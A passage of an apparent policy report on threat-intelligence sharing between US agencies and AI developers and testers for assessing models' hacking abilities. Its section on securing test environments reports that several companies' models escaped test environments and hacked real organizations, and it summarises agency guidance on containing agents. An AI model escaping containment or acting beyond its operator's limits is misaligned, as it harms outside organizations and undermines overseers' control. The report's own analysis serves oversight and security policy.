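An information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, is a body whose members warn each other about attacks. Companies run and fund most of these centers, so the centers can keep working when an agency such as CISA loses staff. In 1998 President Clinton asked the operators of critical infrastructure to set up ISACs, and financial firms opened theirs, FS-ISAC, the following year. Most later centers serve a single sector, such as water, health care or information technology.

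AI developers have no information sharing and analysis center of their own. The White House promised one in July 2025, but as of early December 2026 there was no public sign that it had opened. The government has started a clearinghouse for software flaws, and the largest developers exchange information under a private agreement.

### How a center works

Members usually pay an annual fee that depends on their size. In the early 2010s FS-ISAC charged from a few hundred dollars for a small bank to about $50,000 for its top tier. MS-ISAC, the center for state and local governments, was free to its members until federal support ended in 2025.

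Suppose a bank's security team finds a malicious file on an employee's laptop. The team uploads it to the center's portal, with or without the bank's name, and chooses a Traffic Light Protocol label. The center's analysts compare the file with other members' reports, remove anything that would identify the victim, and send an alert. Other banks can then search their networks for the file.

Anonymity matters because a bank that admits to a break-in may face questions or legal action from its customers and regulator. But anonymity doesn't remove every concern. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health sector's center, wants the government to address the legal risks that stop companies from discussing sensitive incidents, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

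Members also talk to each other directly. The information technology sector's center has a technical committee and special interest groups that often discuss AI threats, according to IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. The centers exchange threat intelligence through a national council, and each has its own links with government.

### What the banks got from the agencies

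The financial sector has gone furthest in connecting its center to classified intelligence. From 2011, FS-ISAC placed representatives on the watch floor of the Department of Homeland Security's cyber operations center. They held Top Secret clearances with access to compartmented information and attended the daily briefings. FS-ISAC also told Congress that people in the sector had obtained more than 250 Secret clearances. A representative on the watch floor could tell officials which part of a classified report the banks needed, then pass on whatever the officials agreed to release. A cleared CISA analyst could do a similar job for AI testers.

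In late 2012 attackers began flooding American banks' websites with traffic, in a campaign that US prosecutors later attributed to Iranians. In April 2013 the FBI gave scores of bank staff temporary clearances and brought them to more than 40 field offices for a secret video conference on who was responsible, Reuters reported. Separately, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security distributed more than 100,000 internet addresses of machines used in the attacks. This unclassified list, rather than the secret briefing, gave the banks information they could load into their filters.

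The closest link to the military was Project Indigo, which CyberScoop revealed in May 2018. Eight of the largest American banks had set up a smaller body under FS-ISAC in 2016 to study risks to the whole financial system. Under Project Indigo, this body informed US Cyber Command about foreign states' attacks on banks by giving it technical data on hacking its members had seen, with identifying details removed. Cyber Command assessed the data and could respond under its own legal powers.

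There seems to be no public record of what the banks received in return, or of any operation that used their data. As far as outsiders can tell, knowledge flowed mostly from the banks to the military, while AI testers need it to flow the other way. Cyber Command dealt with eight rich banks rather than FS-ISAC's thousands of members. The leading AI developers are also few and rich, so an agency might find it easier to trust them with detail than to trust a typical information sharing center.

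### The AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security working with CAISI and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The center would promote the sharing of "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure sectors, according to the plan as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. It would be the first ISAC built around a technology instead of a sector.

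On 3 February 2026, Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said the administration was "absolutely committed" to supporting the industry, but he had no timeline. Agencies were still circulating a draft memo with several options for setting up the center. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that they had not yet settled the balance between government and industry leadership.

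Whether companies or the government would lead the center is an important question to leave open. If the companies led, the center would look like FS-ISAC, and the agencies would contribute when they chose to. If the government led, developers might reasonably worry about what else officials would do with their reports. Andersen worried that a badly designed center would push the industry into later creating "a separate, parallel group," though the Frontier Model Forum's members already had one.

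No later announcement has replaced Andersen's update. CISA is absent from the White House's AI task force. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) presents this absence as a problem for the government's partnerships with industry. It has also weakened CISA's position, so the department that was supposed to lead the AI-ISAC may no longer be the one to decide its future.

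### Use the old centers or build a new one?

IT-ISAC thinks the government doesn't need a new center. It sees AI as one of many tools that attackers use, and nobody has built a separate center for phishing or customized malware. It thinks analysts should look at all threats together so they can tell members which ones matter most. It also points out that nothing prevents agencies from sharing any intelligence they have on AI-driven threats through existing trusted processes.

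IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, because a new center would compete with it for members and for officials' attention. But its last point is hard to answer, since a new center would not declassify anything. If NSA is unwilling to give IT-ISAC a report on how a foreign team works, it is unlikely to give the report to a new center.

The case for a new center depends more on AI companies' knowledge than on the agencies'. CNAS (2026) notes that Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 through its own monitoring. Neither a victim's security team nor an ordinary center would have had the logs from that monitoring. A center for AI developers could use such logs to warn hospitals and power companies. Specialists could also discuss attacks on the models themselves there, a topic that would not interest most of IT-ISAC's members.

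Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance told CyberScoop that "phishing is still phishing" might still hold when AI does the phishing, or that there might be "something fundamentally different" that requires new ways of sharing information (*White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*).

For AI testing, which organizations take part in the AI-ISAC matters more than the hard-to-define differences between AI attacks and ordinary ones. The Action Plan made CAISI one of the center's three founders, whereas existing centers formed around companies that defend networks. CAISI could have asked from the start for the details that testers need, which is probably the best reason for a civilian evaluator to regret the delay.

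### Gold Eagle

The government has been quicker to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form it, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse was to prevent duplicate software scans, confirm the flaws found, and get patches to users in a sensible order. Participation is voluntary for AI companies and infrastructure operators.

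The center opened on 14 July 2026, twelve days late, under the name Gold Eagle. Anyone can submit a report through VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs with the government. Gold Eagle helps check the reports and remove duplicates, and those that meet CISA's requirements become cases in VINCE, according to Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. CISA then coordinates disclosure, which normally gives the software's maker time to prepare a fix before the flaw becomes public.

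Gold Eagle is at least partly operating. The White House (2026) announced at the launch that it had begun to take in and rank flaws. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, a system for passing them to the right people without leaks was still being built. There seem to be no published figures on how many flaws Gold Eagle has handled or how quickly users got the patches.

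Treasury manages the clearinghouse with support from CISA and the Defense Department, but who else takes part is less clear. The White House mentioned open-source software groups and infrastructure companies but named none. Anthropic has said it will join. It has also promised officials advance access to its threat intelligence reports, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), so here too a developer is supplying knowledge to the government. Two weeks after the launch, K&L Gates could find no official guidance on how companies should join or how the government would keep their submissions confidential (*GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026).

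Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports mixed reactions from outside experts. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, thought the clearinghouse could turn noisy AI-generated reports into something defenders can use. But she doubted that the Carnegie Mellon team had enough analysts, so reports might wait weeks or months. She also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would attract every serious attacker. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the firm Corridor, saw no need for the clearinghouse and wanted the government to restaff CISA instead. Industry groups have started at least three coordination projects of their own.

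Companies may hesitate to share details of a flaw that has no fix yet. Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that there was little detail on how the government would protect companies that do. The main legal protection is the 2015 information-sharing law, which is due to expire on 11 December. A senior White House official said at the launch of Gold Eagle that it would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, suggests that participation agreements could fill some of the gap.

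None of this amounts to sharing tradecraft, because a flaw is only one way into a system. Today's models are already good at finding flaws, so a list of flaws would add to what testers have plenty of without giving them any tradecraft, which is scarce.

Gold Eagle could still help testers a little. When a model finds a real flaw during a test, the tester could send it to Gold Eagle. Recently discovered flaws also make good test material, though a careful tester would wait for the patch before using one.

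The order in which Gold Eagle ranks flaws might be more revealing. Cybersecurity Dive suggests that the government could use its knowledge of foreign hackers' intentions to decide which patches matter most. If NSA's advice moved an obscure industrial program to the top of the list, a tester might guess that some state was interested in it, without receiving any classified information. That guess would be unreliable, since a program may rank high simply because thousands of hospitals use it. An agency might also stop influencing the list if it noticed testers reading it this way.

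### The developers' own agreement

The Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025 that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards; attempts to break into models or manipulate them; and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including hacking abilities. The Forum's head, Chris Meserole, described this private channel to Congress in June 2026.

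No agency is a party to the agreement, so members share no government secrets under it unless one of them has obtained a releasable version elsewhere. This makes the agreement easy to use, since a Canadian or Indian employee can read the same report as an American one. If Google finds that its model can carry out a particular step of an intrusion, Anthropic's testers can check their own model for the same ability the next day.

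The members are also competitors, so a company may be slow to tell the others about its new model's impressive capabilities. Antitrust lawyers also dislike meetings where rivals discuss unreleased products, and the 2015 law's antitrust protection probably doesn't cover findings about what a model can do. In July 2026 members of the House introduced a bill on how antitrust law applies to sharing information about the risks of frontier models. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), a page from a science policy news service, lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors but no action after the bill's introduction.

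### What network owners can tell a tester

Members of a center mostly share what they saw on their own networks. This is ideal for defenders, who may soon receive the same malicious file. Testers can use some of it too, such as the reports on the Citrix attacks, but a typical alert is written to help someone block an attack and leaves out most of the information needed to establish a human baseline.

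Victims often have records of when the steps of an intrusion happened. Suppose a bank's logs show that an intruder entered at 9 a.m. on Monday and took over an administrator's account at noon on Wednesday, 51 hours later. The bank can't tell whether the intruder worked that whole time or spent three hours on the bank and the rest asleep, busy with other victims or waiting for a superior's approval. An agency that is watching the intruder's own computers might be able to tell. I suspect classified knowledge would improve a baseline most by separating working time from elapsed time.

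Elapsed times would still be worth collecting, because they set an upper limit on how long a step took. A center could ask members for anonymous timelines of past break-ins and give testers the ranges. The sample would leave out undetected intruders, who are presumably the most skilled.

AI developers have different information. When an attacker uses a developer's model, the developer's logs record each request and when it arrived, so the developer can see how fast the attacker works with the model's help. To measure uplift, the developer also needs to know how fast the same attacker works without the model. An agency that has followed the attacker for years may know this. Neither the planned center nor the Forum's agreement requires anyone to combine the two figures.

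### Whether testers could join

Most centers admit companies from the sector they serve. A private testing group might qualify for IT-ISAC as a technology company if it could show that it had something to contribute. It would receive the same reports as other members, under the same labels, so it could not include the contents of an AMBER report in a published test. CAISI, a federal agency, would more naturally deal with a center as a government partner than as a member. Britain's AISI is a foreign government body, so it would probably have to go through NCSC or CAISI.

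Contributing may be the bigger difficulty. A testing group doesn't run a bank or power grid and sees few attacks of its own. It could warn members about what new models can do, which they would value, but developers usually show testers unreleased models in confidence. The Forum's agreement limits sharing more strictly, since it covers only the Forum's members.

Developers can also reach a center as suppliers. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC, began a pilot in which state and local governments use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses and decide which to fix first. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) notes that many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees. OpenAI may learn what poorly defended networks look like, which would help in building realistic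 easy targets, but it would learn much less about skilled attackers.

### AI as a critical infrastructure sector

AI is not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors the federal government recognizes. In August 2026, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed adding it, with CISA as the lead agency for the sector's cybersecurity. The group argues that so many services now depend on a few models that one attack could spread across several sectors, according to Johnson (2026) in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*.

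Designation brings free services, help after incidents and threat intelligence tailored to the sector. It would also give AI companies a good claim to a sector council and to Homeland Security clearances. But their staff can already qualify for those clearances, and large developers can take part through the information technology sector. Designation would mainly give AI companies higher priority, without entitling them to any particular secret. The intelligence they received would be chosen to protect their models and data centers, not to improve their tests of hacking ability.

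It could matter more for private testers, because the proposal's definition of the AI sector includes "evaluation and alignment systems". A company that tests models could argue that it belongs to the sector. It would then have standing to ask for briefings and clearances without relying on the developer whose model it is testing.

Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expects frontier models to count as critical infrastructure one day, in either a new sector or an existing one. He also expects agencies to compete over who leads. Commerce and Treasury have both become more prominent in AI policy under Trump. If CISA led, testers would be asking a civilian agency to obtain NSA's knowledge for them, whereas if Commerce led, the sector would be under the department that already houses CAISI.

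## One-way threat briefings and declassified reports

An intelligence agency can also inform AI developers by holding a briefing or releasing a report, without a partnership, joint project or new member body. Recipients decide what to do with the information, and the agency takes no part in any model tests that follow.

An agency can share threat knowledge through a classified briefing for people given access for a day, an extract from a secret report, a warning to one company, or a public advisory. A public advisory reaches far more people than a classified briefing, but it generally contains less information that only an agency could know.

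### Briefings for a day

Russian military hackers knocked out much of Viasat's satellite network at the start of the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. American intelligence officials then invited satellite executives to a classified briefing. The government gave temporary clearances, known as "one time read-ons", to executives who had none, Via Satellite (2022) reported. The executives didn't need a government contract either; officials accepted that people in the space industry's sharing center needed to know about threats to satellites.

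State election officials had a similar briefing in February 2018. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, called it a "one-time limited read-in", according to CyberScoop's *ODNI holds classified briefings on election security for all 50 states*. Route Fifty's *State Officials Want More Election Security Intel From Feds* (2018) reports that Washington's secretary of state, Kim Wyman, heard little that was new, and that Mac Warner of West Virginia complained that signing a promise not to talk about the briefing had left officials worse off. A day later, Bill Gardner of New Hampshire still had to ask how certain the government was that Russia had breached the Illinois voter register. An AI tester who was given a figure for attackers' working times would also want to ask how certain it was.

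The intelligence community's Critical Infrastructure Intelligence Initiative held such briefings monthly. According to ODNI's *Critical Infrastructure Intelligence Initiative*, infrastructure operators with Secret clearances could attend by secure video from fusion centers, the state and local offices where police and federal agencies share intelligence. The briefings gave the classified background to recent public alerts to help operators prioritize defenses. ODNI has archived the program's page, and it is not publicly clear whether the briefings continue.

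Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos* proposes that ODNI build channels on this model to carry threat information to industry and to federal agencies' chief AI officers. This information could improve a developer's threat model by explaining why a group matters and what it is after. But these channels would probably also be limited to Secret level, which is too low for most compartmented material, such as a foreign team's working times.

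Time is also limited at these events. CIPAC's *Cross-Sector Classified Intelligence Forum Working Group Agenda* (2024) allows three hours for opening remarks and presentations by four government bodies, only one of which, CISA, specializes in cybersecurity. It lists no time for questions, though the presenters may have taken some.

### Above and below the tear line

An agency can let many more people use a classified report by releasing part of the text, called a tear line, at a less restricted level. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive, sets the rules for tear lines at American intelligence agencies. A tear line must give the substance of the report without identifying sensitive sources, methods or operations. It can still be classified. The tear line for a Top Secret report might be Secret, which would help a cleared engineer but not the engineer's uncleared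 colleagues.

The downgrading works roughly like this:

1. An analyst writes the report and marks it. If it contains threat information and the agency controls any further release, the agency must normally issue it with a tear line. Some products are exempt, including the president's daily brief and finished reports that draw on all kinds of sources.
2. A recipient who needs a different version asks the contact person at the agency that wrote the report. The request has to name the intended readers and use, and it may propose wording.
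3. The agency takes out whatever would expose the source. It may also leave out compartmented information, counterintelligence, covert action, and anything a foreign government supplied with restrictions.
4. The agency approves the wording or refuses. It generally has seven days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to Americans or to infrastructure. It must give a reason for refusing.
5. The requester can appeal to the head of the agency that wrote the report. If the agencies still disagree, their heads can take the dispute to the Director of National Intelligence.

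The directive gives no role to anyone outside the intelligence community, so an AI company would probably need an intelligence office, such as the one at Homeland Security, to make the request and any appeal on its behalf. CAISI is not an intelligence agency either, so it may well need the same help. The agency that wrote the report can refuse the request, and a foreign government that supplied part of the report can in effect refuse it too.

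The seven-day deadline is short compared with the five months AISI spent on its hardest range, but an agency can meet it by refusing to release the information. The rules also require agencies to issue an unclassified tear line with any raw report on a domestic threat that identifies methods of attack, but allow them to leave out compartmented working times.

In 2024 the intelligence community was training a team to downgrade information for companies and building a library of cleared products, according to Defense One's *US intelligence agencies seek closer partnerships with private sector* (2024). There seem to be no public figures on how often agencies grant requests for tear lines.

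### A call to one company

On a Friday in November 2023, an FBI agent called the electricity and water utility in Littleton, a small town in Massachusetts. The agent explained that the utility was one of about 200 victims of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, and asked its manager to click on a link sent to a personal email address. According to the American Public Power Association, the manager thought this was a scam. The manager was still unconvinced after calling the local FBI office, and federal agents arrived on Monday.

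The intruders had been in the utility's network since February, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months*. The FBI called to tell the utility that it had a problem but said little about how the group worked. Sensors that the utility happened to be installing showed when and where the intruders had moved. Officials also asked to keep watching the intruders, which left the network exposed for about another month.

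A warning to an AI developer would probably be similar. It might identify an account that a foreign group was using, and the developer would then find in its own logs what the group had asked the model to do. Those logs could improve a test more than the warning itself would.

A notice is more useful if the recipient can reply. Kristina Walter of NSA's Collaboration Center gave an example in an interview with The Cipher Brief. NSA and its partners noticed a connection from known Chinese infrastructure to a defense contractor's Citrix system and alerted the contractor within hours. The contractor cleaned up its network but reported two weeks later that the intruder was back. From that report, NSA concluded that the attackers were probably using an unknown flaw, which led to a patch.

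### What the Volt Typhoon advisories revealed

Anyone may read a public advisory, and the two main ones on Volt Typhoon show how much an agency may be willing to publish about an intruder's methods. In May 2023 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries released CISA's *People's Republic of China State-Sponsored Cyber Actor Living off the Land*. "Living off the land" means using the administration tools already on a victim's computers, which makes the intruder look like an ordinary administrator. The advisory reproduces commands Volt Typhoon typed, with some details blacked out, and describes how the group routed its traffic through hijacked home and small-office routers.

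The second advisory, CISA, NSA and FBI's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), came out in February and describes a typical intrusion step by step. The group studies the organization and its staff, breaks in through an internet-facing device such as a firewall, and obtains an administrator's password. It moves to the server that manages the network's accounts, quietly searches the logs, copies the password database and probably cracks the passwords elsewhere. It then uses the passwords to look for a way to reach the industrial equipment.

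A test builder could turn this sequence into a cyber range. The advisory also describes habits that should affect scoring, since a model that reached the same server but triggered twenty alarms would not have done what Volt Typhoon does. In some cases the group may have avoided using stolen accounts outside office hours, because that could have set off an alarm. After getting in, it did little except learn about the network and renew its access.

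The advisory is much less useful for a human baseline. It reports that the group had access to some victims' systems for at least five years and stole another victim's password database twice within nine months, but these periods measure how long the group stayed, not how long it worked. One of the most precise public timings comes from a *Wall Street Journal* investigation republished by To Vima. In August 2021, the hackers gained a foothold at the Port of Houston in 31 seconds. That figure covers only one step and excludes the preparation, which included obtaining a previously unknown flaw.

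The public waited either 21 months or about three months for the first advisory, depending on what counts as discovery. The port reported its break-in 21 months earlier, but officials then had one strange incident rather than a campaign. GigaLaw's *Microsoft, NSA Express Concerns Over Chinese Code Found in Guam* reports that intelligence agencies and Microsoft detected the code in Guam's telecommunications systems around February 2023, about three months before the advisory called the activity "recently discovered". Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft, which published its own findings the same day as the advisory, dated the group's activity to mid-2021 and would not explain the timing of its announcement. A three-month delay is tolerable for a test builder because a group's methods change much more slowly than its internet addresses.

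It is hard to tell how much secret intelligence went into the advisories. The first credits private companies with finding the affected networks, and the second is based on the agencies' work at victims' sites. But the *Journal* reports that NSA analysts had separately seen China preparing for cyberattacks in a conflict over Taiwan, and that this helped investigators understand the break-ins. NSA's secret knowledge may therefore have contributed more to the agencies' "high confidence" judgement about the group's intentions than to their account of its methods.

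### Guidance on securing test environments

By October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had disclosed that their models escaped from test environments over the summer and hacked real organizations, as Johnson reported. That month, NIST, NSA and CISA addressed AI developers directly in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for such incidents and which anyone may share.

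The document defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take, and in doing so breaks the limits its operator set. If an attacker planted the instructions, the event falls outside the definition. The recommended precautions include:

- restricting the agent to a short list of permitted network connections
- using machines for one test and then discarding them
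- limiting communication between agents
- telling the agent exactly what is out of bounds
- having people as well as AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them

Testers should also assume that agents will often find and exploit configuration mistakes. This is sound advice for anyone running a cyber range, including AISI, whose hardest range had a misconfigured router. The technical controls build on NIST's public cybersecurity framework, and the newer material concerns model behavior, which developers usually see first. Two of the later practices are for companies to notify the government of incidents and to share information publicly, so the agencies may gain more knowledge through the guidance than they share in it.

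A public alert from CISA on 30 November is more relevant to uplift. It covers agentic offensive frameworks, software that lets AI agents carry out attacks. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, summarizes CISA's view that these tools let attackers work faster and against more organizations without changing their methods or the flaws they target. If that is right, testers can keep their existing lists of attack steps and should worry more about timing. Zurier's summary doesn't give a figure for how much faster attackers have become.

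### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A skilled foreign team needs 144 hours for one step of an intrusion, and an agency knows this from a secret source. A developer's model does the same step in 30 hours. The developer has promised to add safeguards if a model is at least three times as fast as a skilled team. (This is a simplification, because the comparison does not measure uplift.)

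| What the tester receives | Team's time (hours) | Team's time divided by the model's | Does the alarm go off? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| The agency's exact figure | 144 | 4.8 | Yes |
| A briefing: "one to seven days" | 24 to 168 | 0.8 to 5.6 | Unclear |
| A public estimate | 48 | 1.6 | No |

The model is identical in all three rows. The briefing is truthful, since 144 hours is six days, but it is consistent with both a model slower than the team and one more than five times as fast. A tester who takes the middle of the range, 96 hours, gets a ratio of 3.2 and raises the alarm. Another tester might reasonably use the geometric mean, about 63 hours, get a ratio of 2.1, and not raise the alarm.

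The word "days" is also ambiguous. The officials meant 24-hour days, but if the tester assumes eight-hour working days, the range becomes 8 to 56 hours, and even 56 hours gives a ratio of only 1.9. The tester could clear this up with one question, but has no way to ask it.

A better sentence could settle the matter without revealing the exact figure. The alarm goes off at 90 hours, three times the model's 30. If the agency released the words "more than four days", the tester would know that the ratio was above 3.2. The tester would first have to tell the agency that 90 hours was the important number. The tear-line directive allows for this, because requests must state the intended use and may propose wording.

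An agency that knows the cut-off also knows which answer will trigger the safeguards. This gives it some influence over the verdict, even if it answers honestly.

### Cheap, quick and hard to check

These forms of sharing take little time and effort. A one-day read-in avoids the wait for a Top Secret clearance, which takes about eight months on average, and one briefing can serve several rival developers. People can read an unclassified tear line outside a secure room. Civilian testers also keep control of the test, the result and the verdict, which matters if they worry about an agency's influence over judgements on AI models.

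Walter told The Cipher Brief that classified conversations help executives understand a threat and fund the response, but that the people who do the technical work need unclassified information. In an AI company, an executive could attend the classified briefing and then give the test builders more money and time, but the builders would still need a text that can be released to them.

Recipients may be unable to judge what the agency left out. An agency could slant a briefing without lying. One that wants stricter control of AI models might describe only the fastest-moving foreign groups, while one that wants to use a model might choose less alarming examples. There is no public evidence that agencies have slanted briefings to AI developers this way, but a developer would find it hard to tell if they had.

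Honest briefers can also mislead when they don't know about a threat. In the autumn of 2023 President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, held a secret meeting at the White House to warn telecommunications and technology executives about the attacks on infrastructure. The warning was accurate about one Chinese group, but according to the *Journal*, nobody in the room knew that a second, Salt Typhoon, was already working its way into American telecommunications networks.

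ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) offers some protection against slant. It bars a sanitized version from contradicting the classified original and requires their confidence levels to match. If the original gives the figure of 144 hours with low confidence, the released version can't present it as well established. A written confidence level lets a tester decide how much weight to give the figure. If Gardner had been given one, the question about Illinois might not have been necessary. But these rules don't control which reports an agency releases, and outsiders can't check whether agencies follow them.

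Follow-up sessions would deal with more of the problem. In 2024 officials gave one-time read-ins to people from the water industry, who in turn explained the weaknesses of their equipment and the limits of municipal budgets. A follow-up can also show whether a briefing worked, as when a financial firm found signs of Volt Typhoon on its network after a classified session and told the Treasury. AI testers could use a second meeting to ask what "days" meant, how many operations the range was based on, and whether the team had been working the whole time. To get useful answers, they would have to describe their test in some detail, which would make the briefing less one-way.

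There is little evidence on whether these briefings and reports work. GAO identified six common problems, including late sharing, information that recipients couldn't act on, and limited sharing of classified material. At least a third of the 21 organizations in its review named each problem, according to HSToday. GAO also criticized the government's plan for eight information-sharing initiatives for lacking measures of their results.

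The secrecy causes the most trouble for published assessments. A tester can cite the Volt Typhoon advisories, and other people can check whether the test follows them. But testers cannot include a classified briefing in a published report, and they usually can't include a restricted notice either. Niv David, a cybersecurity director at Ericsson, objected, "If it's classified, it isn't sharing, sorry," at the 2022 conference where organizers described the satellite briefing.

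In the invented example, the tester could still publish a useful report stating that the model takes 30 hours and that the developer's alarm goes off if a skilled team needs 90 hours or more. This would reveal no secret and would not rely on the public estimate of 48 hours. Officials who know the real figure could then tell whether the alarm should go off, though most readers could not.

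## Civilian evaluators with access to classified advice

An official who knows from classified sources how long a foreign team takes to carry out a cyberattack could help more by advising testers while they build a model test than by checking the finished report. The classified knowledge can then shape the tasks without appearing in any of them. CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain are civilian bodies that can get this kind of advice, and neither has its own models to sell.

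### TRAINS and the testing agreements

CAISI's standing link with the security agencies is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. CAISI's predecessor, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, set it up in November 2024 and chaired it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members: the Defense Department, including NSA and the department's digital and AI office; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than 10 agencies were taking part.

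Members contribute experts, technical infrastructure and other resources. Together they develop evaluation methods and benchmarks, and run risk assessments and red-team exercises. NIST does not say which member does what. For a hacking test, NSA would probably contribute its knowledge of how foreign teams work, CISA would contribute what it hears from their victims, and the national laboratories would contribute secure computers and long experience of secret research.

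This arrangement avoids the worst problem with clearing a company employee. An NSA analyst and a cleared CAISI scientist who both need to know about an intrusion can read the same report, and the scientist can question the analyst about what it means for the test. The scientist still has to keep the classified information out of CAISI's unclassified evaluations.

CAISI gets the models it tests through voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they regularly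 give feedback through TRAINS.

The agreements also support testing in classified environments, so CAISI could in principle give a model a task that copies a secret technique. Public records don't seem to show how many of the evaluations were classified or how many of CAISI's roughly 30 employees have clearances. A few cleared people could advise on a test but would struggle to run a large one, especially as TRAINS also covers biological, chemical and nuclear risks.

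The published results don't show whether agencies have influenced CAISI's tests. The joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, published on 23 July 2026, names only CAISI and AISI as evaluators. One test was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The other was The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range. NIST published the results a week after the model's release, which left little time for NSA or anyone else to contribute something new.

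### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the story, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order directed a new group to do work that CAISI already did.

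CNN later described wider restrictions. According to Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’*, the White House had CAISI delete its May announcement of the three new agreements because the announcement would conflict with the coming order. CAISI then had to stop communicating with the public and stay out of interagency meetings.

The ban on meetings limits access to classified advice more than the restriction on publishing does, because testers who can't publish can still learn from NSA's analysts as long as they can meet them. The ban on meetings may have been brief or partial, since CAISI joined NSA and CISA in publishing October's guidance on incidents during tests.

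On 26 June Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd noted that the order had created a classified benchmark and left NSA's director to decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. He welcomed NSA's expertise but asked the two officials to let CAISI work alongside the other agencies and publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that publishing findings helps other researchers build on them, and that CAISI's public comparisons had shown Americans the security weaknesses of Chinese models.

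There seems to be no public reply to Budd. The closest is an earlier statement to the *Journal* by White House spokeswoman Liz Huston, who called the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort."

The accounts connect the pause to the implementation of the order, and none suggests that CAISI had given away a secret. Officials could have defended the pause better by pointing out that attackers can learn from a detailed report on an unreleased model which model to get hold of and what to use it for. If classified advice went into the test, attackers might also infer some of what the adviser knew from the choice of tasks. CAISI could avoid most of this risk by publishing later or in less detail.

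The pause was incomplete, because the Kimi K3 assessment appeared six weeks after the *Journal*'s report. Kimi K3 is a Chinese model that its developer was about to let anyone download, so publishing the assessment revealed little about unreleased American models. AISI was a joint author and could perhaps have published it alone. CAISI had often published such work before June, including an evaluation of an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, that covered hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics.

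In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the commerce secretary to justify the restrictions by 1 September. He also complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which it was supposed to study under the administration's own AI Action Plan. Here too there seems to be no public answer.

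CAISI has gone through several leaders. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director in April. Chris Fall resigned in July after about three months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an October report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

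Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November, CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Critics worry that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps funding.

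The move might help CAISI get classified advice, because the national cyber director's office is better placed than a small unit of NIST to get an answer from NSA. But it would do little for public trust. If results pass through the White House first, outsiders cannot tell whether officials withheld a result because it was secret or because it was unwelcome. The White House also had not published its own voluntary testing framework a month after finalizing it in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

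### AISI and the British agencies

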